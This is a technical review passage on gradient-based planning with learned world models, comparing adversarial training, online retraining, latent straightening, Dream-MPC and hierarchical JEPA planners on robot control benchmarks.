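The gradient planner improved on every task and matched or beat CEM run with the original model. Each figure comes from about 50 trials, so the gain on PointMaze is much too large to be chance, but the planner beat CEM there by only three trials.

The first version, from December 2025, didn't include Reacher. It gave 94% for the retrained model on both PointMaze and Wall, compared with 98% and 96% in the revision, and 90% for CEM on PointMaze, compared with 92%. These differences amount to one or two trials each and don't change the conclusion. The revision also adds a comparison with LeWorldModel and a 48-dimensional body-pose task, which is a useful test of gradients in high dimensions because Push-T, PointMaze and Wall have only two numbers per action.

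Comparing the gradient planner on the retrained model with CEM on the original model favours the gradient planner, because CEM also benefited from the retraining. In the first version, CEM with the retrained model scored 92% on Push-T, 98% on PointMaze and 94% on Wall. The gradient planner with the same model matched CEM on two tasks and scored 4 points lower on the third. CEM uses no gradients, so its gains on PointMaze and Wall suggest that adversarial training made the costs more reliable as well as smoother.

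The benefit also depended on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent and replanning, adversarial training raised success from 56% to 66% on Push-T, from 42% to 50% on PointMaze and from 12% to 14% on Wall. The gains were much larger with Adam, which suggests that poor conditioning may have remained a problem after the training smoothed the surface.

Replanning also mattered. When the agent executed a whole plan from Adam without replanning, it succeeded in 82% of trials on Push-T, 70% on PointMaze and 34% on Wall with the retrained model, compared with 54%, 24% and 10% with the original. Most of the retrained model's final success on Wall therefore depended on replanning.

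The method's main practical advantage is speed. Gradient planning with the retrained model matched or nearly matched the best CEM results in about a tenth of the time, and the extra training happens only once.

Adversarial training had mixed results on less familiar tasks. In two of them, a robot arm pushes a rope or a pile of particles into a target shape, and the error is the remaining distance from that shape. Adversarial training cut the gradient planner's error from 1.73 to 0.93 on the rope and from 0.30 to 0.24 on the particles. CEM improved slightly on the rope but got worse on the particles, from 0.22 to 0.28. On Wall with a different world model, IRIS, the gradient planner's success rate rose only from 0% to 8%, and CEM's was at most 6%. Smoothing apparently can't fix a model that gives neither planner a useful objective.

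### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more direct way to close the gap, called Online World Modeling. They take the start and end of a recorded trajectory, use the gradient planner to find actions that lead from one to the other, and run those actions in the simulator. They then train the world model on the resulting states. This resembles DAgger, except that the simulator corrects the world model's predicted states, whereas in DAgger an expert corrects a policy's actions.

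The method targets model exploitation, but with Adam and replanning it helped on only one of three tasks:

| Task | Original model | After online retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% |

Agrawal and colleagues present online retraining as a way to improve gradient planning, but the unchanged results on Push-T and Wall suggest that more data may not be enough. The evidence is strongest on Push-T, where online retraining reversed the gap in prediction errors, so that the model did relatively better on planned actions than on expert ones. Success without replanning rose from 78% to 90% for CEM but went from 54% to 52% for the gradient planner. The new data had apparently improved the model, and a rough cost surface would explain why CEM could use the better model and gradient descent couldn't.

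The other results fit this idea less well. PointMaze is the task where the researchers had clear evidence of model exploitation. When they moved the goal there from 25 to 50 steps away, online retraining, which uses data about the planner's own mistakes, raised success from 70% to 96%, while adversarial training raised it to 88%. On Wall, the success rate of plain gradient descent with replanning rose from 12% to 38% after online retraining, but only to 14% after adversarial training. So which method works better depends on the task and the optimiser.

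Online retraining also used less data than adversarial training on Push-T (6,000 trajectories compared with 20,000) and PointMaze (500 compared with 2,000), though both used 1,920 on Wall. One reason for using fewer is that the simulator is slow. It took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds to run 25 steps, depending on the task, while the world model took 0.03 seconds. Online retraining also made only one pass through its data on each task. A proper test of the idea would keep adding corrected trajectories until success levelled off.

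The fine-tuning results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that a modest amount of corrected data can improve a model's predictions without helping a gradient planner. The 2023 argument depends on the stronger claim that gradient planners stop improving no matter how much data they get, which these experiments don't establish.

### Straightening paths in latent space

A third approach changes the latent space itself. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, trained an encoder so that real trajectories follow nearly straight paths through it. They take the movement between successive latent states, v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t, and penalise changes of direction:

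L_total = L_pred + λ(1 − cos(v_t, v_{t+1}))

L_pred is the usual prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way, so a straight path has no penalty.

Straightening latent paths could help a planner by bringing the straight-line distance between two latent states closer to the number of steps between them. On a winding path, that distance can be small even when the agent has far to travel. In the researchers' mazes, maps of latent distance to a goal came to resemble maps of the shortest distance around the walls, although the training trajectories weren't efficient routes. In another maze, touching the right wall moved the agent instantly to the left side, and in one example the planner used this shortcut. Distance in the straightened space can therefore reflect the environment's dynamics as well as visual similarity.

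The other benefit concerns conditioning. For a linear model z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t, the researchers prove that the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature is at most

κ(B)² ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^{2(K−1)}

where K is the number of steps, κ(B) measures how unevenly actions affect the state, and ε measures how far A is from leaving the state unchanged. In the earlier example with growth factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the ratio was about 12,500 after 50 steps. With factors of 1.01 and 0.99, it would be only 2.7.

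Conditioning is probably not the main reason for the experimental gains, however. The world models predict five actions at a time, so a 25-step plan needs only five predictions. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the ratio after five predictions is only 2.2. The theorem also covers a cost that has no bad local minima, so it can't show that straightening removes them. Evidence on that point comes from one Push-T problem, for which the researchers fixed the first action at each point on a grid and optimised the rest of the plan. The resulting cost surface was closer to a single bowl after straightening.

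The main experiments started from DINO-WM. One version added a small network that compressed its image features, and another added both the network and the penalty. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of gradient descent followed by that of CEM, both without replanning.

| Task | DINO-WM | Compressed features | Compressed and straightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 53%, 87% | 80%, 92% | 91%, 100% |
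| U-shaped maze | 35%, 88% | 44%, 75% | 94%, 94% |
| Medium maze | 41%, 88% | 72%, 93% | 83%, 87% |
| Push-T | 56%, 71% | 70%, 71% | 77%, 80% |

Without extra recordings, straightening brought gradient descent close to CEM, which took about ten times as long. The penalty produced almost all of the improvement on the U-shaped maze, but the compression alone produced more than half of it on the other three tasks. With replanning, gradient descent on the straightened model reached 100% on Wall and the U-shaped maze, 99% on the medium maze and 85% on Push-T.

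Planning success can also depend heavily on the latent space. When Wang and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch without the penalty, both gradient descent and CEM succeeded in only 1% of Wall trials. With the penalty, gradient descent succeeded in 85% and CEM in 90%. Since CEM had failed just as badly without the penalty, the original problem was much more likely to be a misleading planning objective or poor predictions than a weakness of gradient descent.

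Push-T goals 50 steps away remained difficult. With replanning, DINO-WM reached 27% of them, and the compressed model reached 27% without straightening and 24% with it. Straightening improved the encoder trained from scratch from 29% to 33%. Adding a second, smoother distance to the planning cost helped slightly, but the best result was 36%. In a failed example, the predicted rollout no longer matched the real movement of the block, and a better cost surface can't correct that. On the medium maze, the straightening penalty raised success at this distance from 72% to 88% with the compressed model and from 48% to 99% with the encoder trained from scratch.

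Straightness alone also doesn't predict which world model will plan best. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compared models on a robot cube task, where LeWorldModel had the straightest paths but lower planning success. Also training the latent states to match the physical state improved planning on all four tasks in that study. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) found, though, that adding the straightening penalty to LeWorldModel could improve its planning, most clearly on a cube task and in Two-Rooms. A straighter path helps when the encoder also keeps the information the task depends on, such as the cube's exact position.

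## Starting the planner from a policy's guess: Dream-MPC

A planner can also avoid a bad local minimum by starting from a better plan. A trained policy can provide that plan, so gradient descent only has to correct the policy's mistakes. But gradient descent tends to settle in a local minimum near its starting point, so the final plan still depends largely on the policy's guess.

### The 2023 hybrid

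Besides Grad-MPC, *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* tested a hybrid called Policy+Grad-MPC. The researchers took Dreamer agents that had trained for 500,000 environment steps, let the policy propose actions, and then changed those actions by gradient ascent on the predicted value:

a ← a + α∇V

As with Grad-MPC, the published formula has a minus sign here, which is probably a misprint. Both test tasks had sparse rewards, but a value function can rise steadily as the agent gets closer to success, so it can give the planner a gradient even where the reward is flat.

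| Task | Dreamer's policy | Policy+Grad-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 608.5 ± 336.7 | 725.6 ± 237.3 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse reward | 639.5 ± 64.2 | 701.2 ± 40.3 |

The gain on ball in cup is much smaller than the spread of either score, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain on cart-pole is about as large as the spread, so it is a little more convincing, but each task had only three trained agents.

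Spieler and Behnke couldn't reproduce these results, because the 2023 paper leaves out implementation details and has no official code. They wrote their own version and ran it on four other tasks. It scored lower than Dreamer's policy on three of them: 591 against 751 on cheetah run, 158 against 182 on hopper hop, and 556 against 575 on walker run. It scored higher on acrobot swing-up, with 144 against 134. Only the cheetah gap is large compared with the spread between runs.

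Their version looked only one step ahead, which they consider too short for most problems. At that horizon, gradient ascent climbs nearly the same value estimates that trained the policy, so it may have little left to improve. Their planner also seems to have run during training, whereas the 2023 researchers added theirs to agents that were already trained. The rerun shows that the hybrid is unreliable, but it doesn't overturn the original result, because none of the four tasks had sparse rewards.

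### TD-MPC2 and BMPC

Spieler and Behnke's method, Dream-MPC, replaces the planner in an existing agent. They tested it mainly on TD-MPC2 and BMPC, which normally plan with MPPI.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent with five learned parts: an encoder, a predictor of the next latent state, a reward predictor, a policy and a Q-function. A Q-function estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. TD-MPC2 scores a three-step plan as

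J(a) = r̂_t + γr̂_{t+1} + γ²r̂_{t+2} + γ³Q(ẑ_{t+3}, a_{t+3})

TD-MPC2's planner tries 512 plans per round, 24 of them from the policy. The rest are sampled from a Gaussian initially centred on the previous decision's solution shifted forward by one step. TD-MPC2 therefore already uses warm starts, but its many random samples also let it find plans quite unlike the policy's.

The Q-function estimates the return from following the policy, but the planner chooses the agent's actions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that this mismatch lets errors persist, because if the Q-function overestimates the value of a state that the planner never visits, the agent collects no data to correct it. They found that TD-MPC2 overestimated returns by 15% on a hopping robot with 4 numbers per action, by 231% on a trotting dog, and by 2,159% on a running humanoid with 61 numbers per action.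 Spieler and Behnke found a smaller error on a running dog, and it changed from overestimation to underestimation late in training, so the mismatch may not fully explain the errors.

BMPC reduces the mismatch by training its policy to imitate the planner. Replanning for every training example would be far too slow, so after every ten updates the agent replans for just 20 stored states and saves the results for later training. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that BMPC needed an average of 90,000 environment steps to reach a high score on seven difficult walking and running tasks, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

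They also tested why the better policy helped. Scores on dog run and humanoid run didn't improve when the policy only supplied plans to MPPI, but they did when the agent also learned its value function from that policy. A good policy can therefore help a planner mainly by making its value estimates more accurate. Better starting plans may matter more to a gradient planner, which tries far fewer alternatives than MPPI.

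### How Dream-MPC chooses an action

Dream-MPC repeats the following steps at every decision:

1. Sample five plans from the policy. For each one, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the policy chooses again from there, for three steps.
2. Blend each action with the one planned for the same moment at the previous decision, giving the older action a weight of 0.1.
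3. Roll each plan out and compute its score from the predicted rewards, the value at the end and a penalty for uncertainty.
4. Change each plan by one gradient step of size 0.1 to raise its score.
5. Execute the first action of the plan with the highest score.

Blending in the older actions carries over some of the improvement from earlier gradient steps, so the planner doesn't start afresh each time. The score is

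J = Σ (γ^h r̂_h − λu_h) + γ³Q − λu₃

where the sum covers the three steps, h = 0, 1 and 2, and λ is 0.01. TD-MPC2 trains five copies of its Q-function, and u is the average of their estimates multiplied by their standard deviation. Suppose the five estimates are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. Their standard deviation is about 1.4, so the penalty is 0.01 × 100 × 1.4 = 1.4. If they are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, the average is the same but the penalty is about 28. The aim is to avoid plans that look good only because the value function is guessing.

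Spieler and Behnke multiply the penalty by the average so that one setting of λ can suit different tasks. But doubling all the estimates doubles the return and quadruples the penalty, so the penalty still has more weight relative to the return on tasks with large returns.

Each decision needs 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 evaluations of the world model, compared with 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 for MPPI with its usual six rounds. The count is this low partly because the published algorithm scores each plan before its gradient step but not after, so it doesn't check whether the step improved the plan.

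The saving in time is much smaller, because a graphics processor can evaluate hundreds of plans at once and a gradient step also needs a backward pass. On acrobot swing-up, a decision took 18.2 milliseconds with Dream-MPC and 18.8 with BMPC's MPPI planner. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared gradient steps with extra samples. On the same nominal budget, the median decision took 41 milliseconds with gradients and 8 without. Dream-MPC's low count may be more useful on a robot whose onboard computer can't run many rollouts in parallel.

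### Results on 24 tasks

The main experiment covered eight tasks from each of the DeepMind Control Suite, HumanoidBench and Meta-World. Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC with MPPI as usual, then replaced MPPI with Dream-MPC for the tests. Compared with BMPC's own planner, Dream-MPC raised the mean normalised score by 20.5% and the interquartile mean by 26.7%. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme results affect it less.

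| Agent and benchmark | Policy alone | Dream-MPC | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC, Control Suite | 706 | 725 | 711 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 428 | 874 | 769 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2, Control Suite | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With BMPC, the clearest benefit is on HumanoidBench, where Dream-MPC beat the policy alone on all eight tasks and MPPI on seven. It scored 302 on the running task, compared with 91 for the policy and 139 for MPPI. On the Control Suite, its average gain over MPPI was only 2%. On Meta-World, Dream-MPC did much better than MPPI, but the policy without planning did slightly better still. Part of the reported improvement over BMPC therefore comes from a benchmark where MPPI made a good policy worse.

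Dream-MPC was less successful with TD-MPC2's weaker policy. It closed less than a quarter of the gap between the policy and MPPI on the Control Suite. On HumanoidBench, almost all of its average gain came from one reaching task. On the running task it raised the score only from 8 to 10, while MPPI scored 136.

MPPI found much better plans with the same world model and value function, so by Yin and colleagues' reasoning, a better search would have avoided most of the gradient planner's shortfall. The uncertainty penalty doesn't explain the shortfall on the Control Suite, because adding it to MPPI lowered the average only from 657 to 652. But the gradient planner may not have been stuck in a local minimum. Spieler and Behnke report that more gradient steps improved the TD-MPC2 version, so part of the problem was that it stopped too early.

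The method also worked from camera images. On six Control Suite tasks, BMPC agents averaged 521 with Dream-MPC, 504 with MPPI and 487 with the policy alone.

Another test put Dream-MPC into Dreamer, with a 15-step horizon and no uncertainty penalty. For comparison, the researchers also ran CEM with help from Dreamer's policy:

| Task | Dreamer's policy | CEM with the policy | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
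| Acrobot swing-up | 134 ± 91 | 12 ± 26 | 147 ± 101 |
| Cheetah run | 751 ± 111 | 674 ± 20 | 836 ± 49 |
| Hopper hop | 182 ± 43 | 43 ± 42 | 298 ± 86 |
| Walker run | 575 ± 33 | 638 ± 21 | 632 ± 52 |

Dream-MPC averaged higher than the policy on every task, though the difference on acrobot was negligible. The contrast with the rerun of Policy+Grad-MPC suggests that a longer horizon and several starting plans help. In this test Dream-MPC also chose the actions during training, so some of its advantage may come from better training data.

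The 24-task comparison leaves out some strong recent agents. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists scores of 358 for BMPC and 852 for Lin and colleagues' agent on HumanoidBench's running task. Beating BMPC therefore no longer means beating the best agent on that task. These scores can't be compared directly with Dream-MPC's 302, because BMPC scored only 139 in Spieler and Behnke's tests.

### What the policy and the gradient step contribute

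Spieler and Behnke tested Dream-MPC with trained BMPC agents, removing one of its parts at a time. Button Press is a Meta-World task with a robot arm, and Reach is the HumanoidBench reaching task.

| Version | Acrobot swing-up | Humanoid run | Button Press | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dream-MPC | 596 | 531 | 0.67 | 4,348 |
| Policy alone | 564 | 458 | 1.00 | 2,117 |
| Random starts instead of the policy | 554 | 7 | 0.70 | 842 |
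| No gradient step | 579 | 496 | 0.97 | 2,362 |
| No uncertainty penalty | 583 | 524 | 1.00 | 4,239 |

The policy's guess matters most on humanoid run. Removing it lowered the score from 531 to 7, even though the planner instead started from 512 random plans and took five gradient steps on each. On acrobot, where each action is a single number, removing the guess lowered the score by only 42 points.

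This shows that the planner needs a good start on the humanoid, but local minima are only one possible reason. A three-step humanoid plan contains 63 numbers, so 512 random plans may include nothing close to a good one, and five small gradient steps may not be enough to reach one. Random actions can also lead to states where the world model and value function are wrong. Comparing the predicted returns of the two sets of plans, as in the known-solution test, would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't report this.

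The gradients may also be worse after a random start. Spieler and Behnke measured them on a simulated pendulum, comparing Dream-MPC with Grad-MPC, which starts from random plans. With the true dynamics, the gradients neither vanished nor exploded as the horizon grew. With a learned model, they became more variable, and much more so for Grad-MPC. The signal-to-noise ratio of Grad-MPC's gradients fell sharply at horizons beyond ten steps, while Dream-MPC's stayed fairly stable.

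The gradient step accounts for only part of the improvement over the policy. On humanoid run, sampling several plans, blending in the older actions and choosing the best raised the score from 458 to 496, and the gradient step raised it to 531. With three trained agents per version, that last gain isn't much larger than the spread between agents. On Reach, however, the other steps raised the score only from 2,117 to 2,362, and the gradient step raised it to 4,348. Gradients may suit Reach for the same reason that Adam did well in Terver and colleagues' reaching tests, where the arm could succeed by always moving closer to its target.

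Planning hurt performance on Button Press. The policy alone succeeded every time, but Dream-MPC scored 0.67 ± 0.47, which is what one complete failure among three agents would give. Removing the uncertainty penalty restored the score to 1.00, so the penalty is a likelier cause than a local minimum. The policy's action was already good, and the planner moved away from it to improve a misleading objective. This is weak evidence, though, because the drop may reflect a single failed agent.

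Some evidence supports the penalty. When BMPC agents controlled the running dog, episodes in which the copies of the Q-function disagreed more had much lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.80 with Dream-MPC and −0.93 with the policy alone. But when Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to TD-MPC2's MPPI planner, the score on Reach fell from 5,037 to 399.

A more accurate world model doesn't guarantee that planning will help either. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding MPC to an agent called MR.Q made it perform worse, even though MR.Q's model was more accurate than that of TD-MPC2, which benefits from planning. It also reports that collecting data with MPC can itself make a value function overestimate returns, much as Lin and colleagues found.

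### Why training with the planner can converge early

In most of these tests, MPPI had collected the training data. When Spieler and Behnke used Dream-MPC to collect TD-MPC2's data as well, it matched or beat MPPI on simpler tasks but levelled off at a lower score on difficult ones such as dog run.

Dream-MPC attributes this to a lack of exploration. All five plans come from the policy, and one small gradient step leaves them close to it. The agent therefore keeps collecting data about behaviour close to the policy's own, and its value function learns little about anything else. In the earlier wall example, five slight variations of pushing would never reach the corner. MPPI's random samples occasionally reach new states, which the value function can learn from.

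Imitation could make the problem worse, because copying a planner that stays close to the policy would change the policy little. Spieler and Behnke therefore didn't train BMPC with Dream-MPC. BMPC adds noise to the policy when it replans and rewards the policy for varying its actions. Spieler and Behnke suggest similar measures might help a gradient planner.

In the Dreamer test, however, planning during training sped up learning without an early plateau. Those tasks had at most six numbers per action, and the agent added random noise to every action, which may have provided enough exploration.

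Staying close to familiar actions can even help when the agent can't collect more data. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) trained world models on a fixed set of recordings that covered a limited range of states and actions. Gradient-based planning did better than sampling on simulated robot-arm tasks. This may have been because sampling strayed more often into states where the model's predictions were poor, as the earlier work on Dream-MPC had suggested it would.

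### Starting in the right valley

The earlier two-valley cost, C(a) = (a² − 1)² + 0.3a, illustrates the benefits and limits of a warm start. The better valley is to the left of the barrier near a = 0.075, and the worse valley is to the right.

Suppose the policy proposes a = 0.5, where the cost is about 0.71. A gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the action to 0.62 and lowers the cost to about 0.57, but it also moves the action further into the worse valley. More steps would bring it to that valley's minimum, near 0.96.

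Sampling several actions from the policy helps only if the policy's actions vary enough. If the actions are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that at least one of five samples falls on the better side of the barrier is about 8%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance rises to about 67%.

The planner must also keep the right sample. An action of −0.1 is in the better valley, but its cost is about 0.95, and one gradient step lowers it only to about 0.89. A planner that compares plans at that point would choose the one that started at 0.5. Taking more steps before choosing would solve the problem in this example, but it would take more computation.

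A planner's performance can depend heavily on how widely it searches around the policy's guess. Cai and colleagues compared a planner that takes gradient steps with one that draws extra samples, starting both from the policy's plan. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, the planner with gradient steps scored 107 points lower than the other before they jointly tuned its step size and how far the first samples spread around the policy's plan, and 60 points higher afterwards.

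A wider spread may not be enough if good actions lie in two separate groups, because a Gaussian policy puts many of its samples in the gap between them. Ye and Elsheikh (2026) point out in *DPMPC* that separate runs of MPPI from the same state can settle on different good actions. They store the results of several runs for each state and train a diffusion policy on them, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated value. The policy can then propose plans near more than one local minimum.

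This could also make the value function more accurate. Ye and Elsheikh divide its error into two parts:

estimate − planner's return = (estimate − policy's return) + (policy's return − planner's return)

The last difference disappears if the policy matches the planner exactly, but a policy with a single peak can't do that when the planner's actions form several groups. On HumanoidBench's running task, BMPC's value error was between 55% and 82% at three points in training. BOOM, another agent with a single-peaked policy, reduced its error from 69% to 29%, so the policy's shape can't explain all of BMPC's error.

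DPMPC scored higher on average than its competitors across 14 tasks. It plans with MPPI, as does Du and colleagues' ELVIS, which keeps several groups of plans during the search. Neither result shows how much a gradient planner would gain from starting near several different local minima, though a planner that takes only one small step from each guess seems to need that variety more than MPPI does.

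## Splitting the task into subgoals: H-JEPA and CriticJEPA

Unlike a warm start, which changes where gradient descent begins, a subgoal changes the cost it minimises. The 2023 paper *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* proposes, as future work, a hierarchy in which a policy sets subgoals for Grad-MPC. This approach relies on the local optimum also being the global one when a goal is simple enough.

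The earlier wall example shows why splitting the task into subgoals could help. With the wall's top corner as a subgoal, the agent can walk straight to the corner in 5 steps and then straight to the goal in another 5. Without the subgoal, the planner needs a horizon of 8 steps before the detour even has the lower cost.

A hierarchical planner chooses the corner with a second search that takes longer steps. If each upper-level step covers 5 ordinary ones, the detour is two steps long. Heading into the wall is still a local minimum for the upper search, but a shorter plan has fewer choices to get right. In the earlier two-valley calculation, a plan with ten choices needed about 1,700 random restarts for a 95% chance of getting them all right. With two choices, each start succeeds with probability 0.53² ≈ 0.28, so ten restarts are enough.

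### Two levels of search

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced a method called HWM, which uses two world models with the same encoder. The lower model predicts one short step at a time, while the upper model predicts the state at the end of a whole chunk of actions. Another network compresses each chunk into a few numbers, called a macro-action, so that the upper search has fewer numbers to find. The planner works as follows:

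1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Search for a sequence of macro-actions that brings the upper model's final prediction close to the goal.
3. Take the first predicted state in that sequence as the subgoal.
4. Search for actions that bring the lower model's prediction close to the subgoal.
5. Execute the first few actions, then return to step 1.

The researchers searched with CEM and MPPI, so their results are about the hierarchy, not gradient descent. The flat planners in the table use only the lower level.

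| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| New mazes, medium routes | 84% | 95% |
| New mazes, long routes | 44% | 83% |
| Real robot arm, pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot arm, pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |

The benefit grows with the distance to the goal. On the long maze routes, where the flat planner only matched the HIQL policy, HWM does much better than both. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the paper's comparison of model sizes lists 63% for the flat planner instead of 44%. Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, since on Push-T goals 75 steps away, the hierarchy reached 61% with 94 million parameters, while a flat model with 98 million reached 15%.

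The robot-arm test used the V-JEPA 2-AC planner from the earlier comparison with Octo, but without pictures of the intermediate stages. Adding one picture of the grasp raised the flat planner's success rate from 0% to 80% for both objects, so its world model could predict each half of the task well enough. The flat planner planned only six steps ahead, and the arm has to move away from its final position to grasp the object. The failures could therefore come from a short horizon or a greedy cost as easily as from a weak search.

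On the same tasks, the policy Octo succeeded in only 20% of cup trials and 10% of box trials, even when given the picture of the grasp. A newer policy, π₀.₅-DROID, took its instructions in words and reached 68% and 36%. HWM did better than π₀.₅-DROID on the box and about as well on the cup, using far less training data.

### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) tests a hierarchy that uses gradient descent at every level. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts encodings of future images instead of the images themselves. H-JEPA stacks up to four JEPAs, each with its own latent space. A level-1 prediction covers five simulator steps, and the interval doubles with each higher level.

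Each higher encoder takes the latent states of the level below as input. It is trained to produce states that its own level can predict, so it tends to drop details that change too fast. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot with eight joints has to cross a maze, the higher levels keep the robot's position but lose much of its leg pose. This should improve the planning cost when the goal is a place, because differences in leg pose affect it less.

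To compare a level-1 prediction with a level-2 subgoal, the planner first passes the prediction through the level-2 encoder E₂:

C₁(a) = ‖E₂(ẑ⁽¹⁾) − ẑ⁽²⁾_subgoal‖²

Each level starts from a batch of 25 to 800 random plans and improves them with up to 90 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam. It then keeps the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

The table gives average success rates over three trained models on 50 tasks each. In FourRoom, a dot moves between rooms whose doors may be closed. In Cube, a robot arm has to pick up and place a cube.

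| Task | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

A second level helped on every task, and a third helped on all but Push-T. Zhang and colleagues think Push-T's short recordings caused the collapse there. Deeper models need longer training clips, so the three-level and four-level models could use only 58% and 14% as many clips as the one-level model. On the other tasks, planning with three levels also took less computation than planning with one.

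The hierarchy could help by improving the cost or by shortening each search. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the flat search and the level-1 model but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space. With the three-level AntMaze model, this gave a success rate of at most 22%, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy. On FourRoom, changing the cost alone raised success from 43% to 71%, while the full hierarchy reached 96%. On Cube, the level-3 cost lowered success from 25% to 14%. A more abstract cost can help, but the subgoals account for most of the gain on AntMaze.

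Zhang and colleagues also found direct support for the 2023 idea about simpler goals. They measured how steadily the planning cost fell along expert trajectories, on a scale where 1 means it fell at every step. The cost of reaching the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, depending on the task, while the cost of reaching the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00. A planner using the subgoal cost therefore has less need to accept temporary increases. However, they measured the cost only along expert trajectories, and a search can still get stuck in local minima elsewhere.

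### Subgoals that the lower level can't use

A hierarchy can also make planning worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to LeWorldModel without changing the original model. On Push-T goals 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they took subgoals from recorded trajectories instead, the lower planner reached 73.3%, so the upper level's subgoals were the main problem.

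They traced this to model exploitation by CEM in the upper search. With recorded macro-actions, the upper model's error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. CEM had found sequences that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor first subgoal, which is the one the lower planner has to reach.

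Keeping the search close to macro-actions from the training data raised success to 48.7%. Planning the subgoals once at the start, instead of repeatedly revising them, raised it further to 64.0%. For goals 75 steps away, revising the subgoals worked better, with 32.7% success compared with 22.0% for fixed subgoals and 18.0% for the flat planner.

The upper level might also choose more useful subgoals if it could predict the lower planner's failures. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) trains the upper level to predict where the lower planner will end up when it pursues a subgoal. The method reached 50.7% on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks. Replacing this prediction with an ordinary upper-level world model removed most of the gain.

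### Different runs solve different tasks

H-JEPA limits its macro-actions to the range seen in training, but its gradient search is still unreliable. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the search three times on the same 50 AntMaze tasks with one trained three-level model, changing only the random starting plans. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, an average of 72%, but 92% of the tasks were solved by at least one run.

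All three runs solved the same 22 tasks, and 4 tasks went unsolved in every run. If every task had the same 72% chance of success in each run, we would expect all three runs to solve about 19 tasks and all three to miss about one. The actual figures are not far from this, so much of the difference between success and failure came from the random starts.

This would be expected if the search were getting stuck in different local minima, but raising the number of starting plans at the lowest level from 100 to 500 didn't help. Three new runs with 500 averaged 70%. The upper levels kept their original numbers, so the test doesn't rule out local minima there.

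Changing only the random start at the top level of the hierarchy switched 44% of the tasks between success and failure, and changing only the bottom level's switched 38%. Replanning probably amplifies these effects, because a small difference in the first actions gives every later search a different starting state.

The researchers also converted the top level's subgoals into positions in the maze. On the tasks whose outcomes varied, 14.3% of subgoals in failed runs were within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs. Bad subgoals may have caused the failures, but a robot already stuck beside a wall would also tend to get subgoals near it.

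### Why more gradient steps stop helping

To test the search more directly, Liu and colleagues saved the simulator's full state at 720 moments when the robot was about to replan. From each one, they executed the plans that H-JEPA had found after different numbers of gradient steps. The executed error is the squared latent distance between the state the robot reached and its current subgoal:

| Gradient steps | 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
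|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed error | 25.3 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 23.4 |

The predicted error kept falling and ended at about 6.7, so the model underestimated the real error by 16.7. If the search had been stuck in a local minimum, the predicted error would have stopped falling too. After the first 10 steps, the planner kept lowering its objective, the predicted error, without improving what the robot did.

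The reason follows from splitting the predicted cost into the true cost and the model's optimism ε, which is the amount by which it underestimates the cost of a plan:

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

Gradient descent changes the plan in the direction

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

The first term lowers the true cost and the second increases the model's error. For a small step of size η, the true cost changes by approximately

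ΔC_true ≈ −η(‖∇C_true‖² − ∇C_true · ∇ε)

Early in the search, the true gradient is often large, so the true cost falls. Near a minimum of the true cost, the true gradient approaches zero, so the error mostly determines the update.

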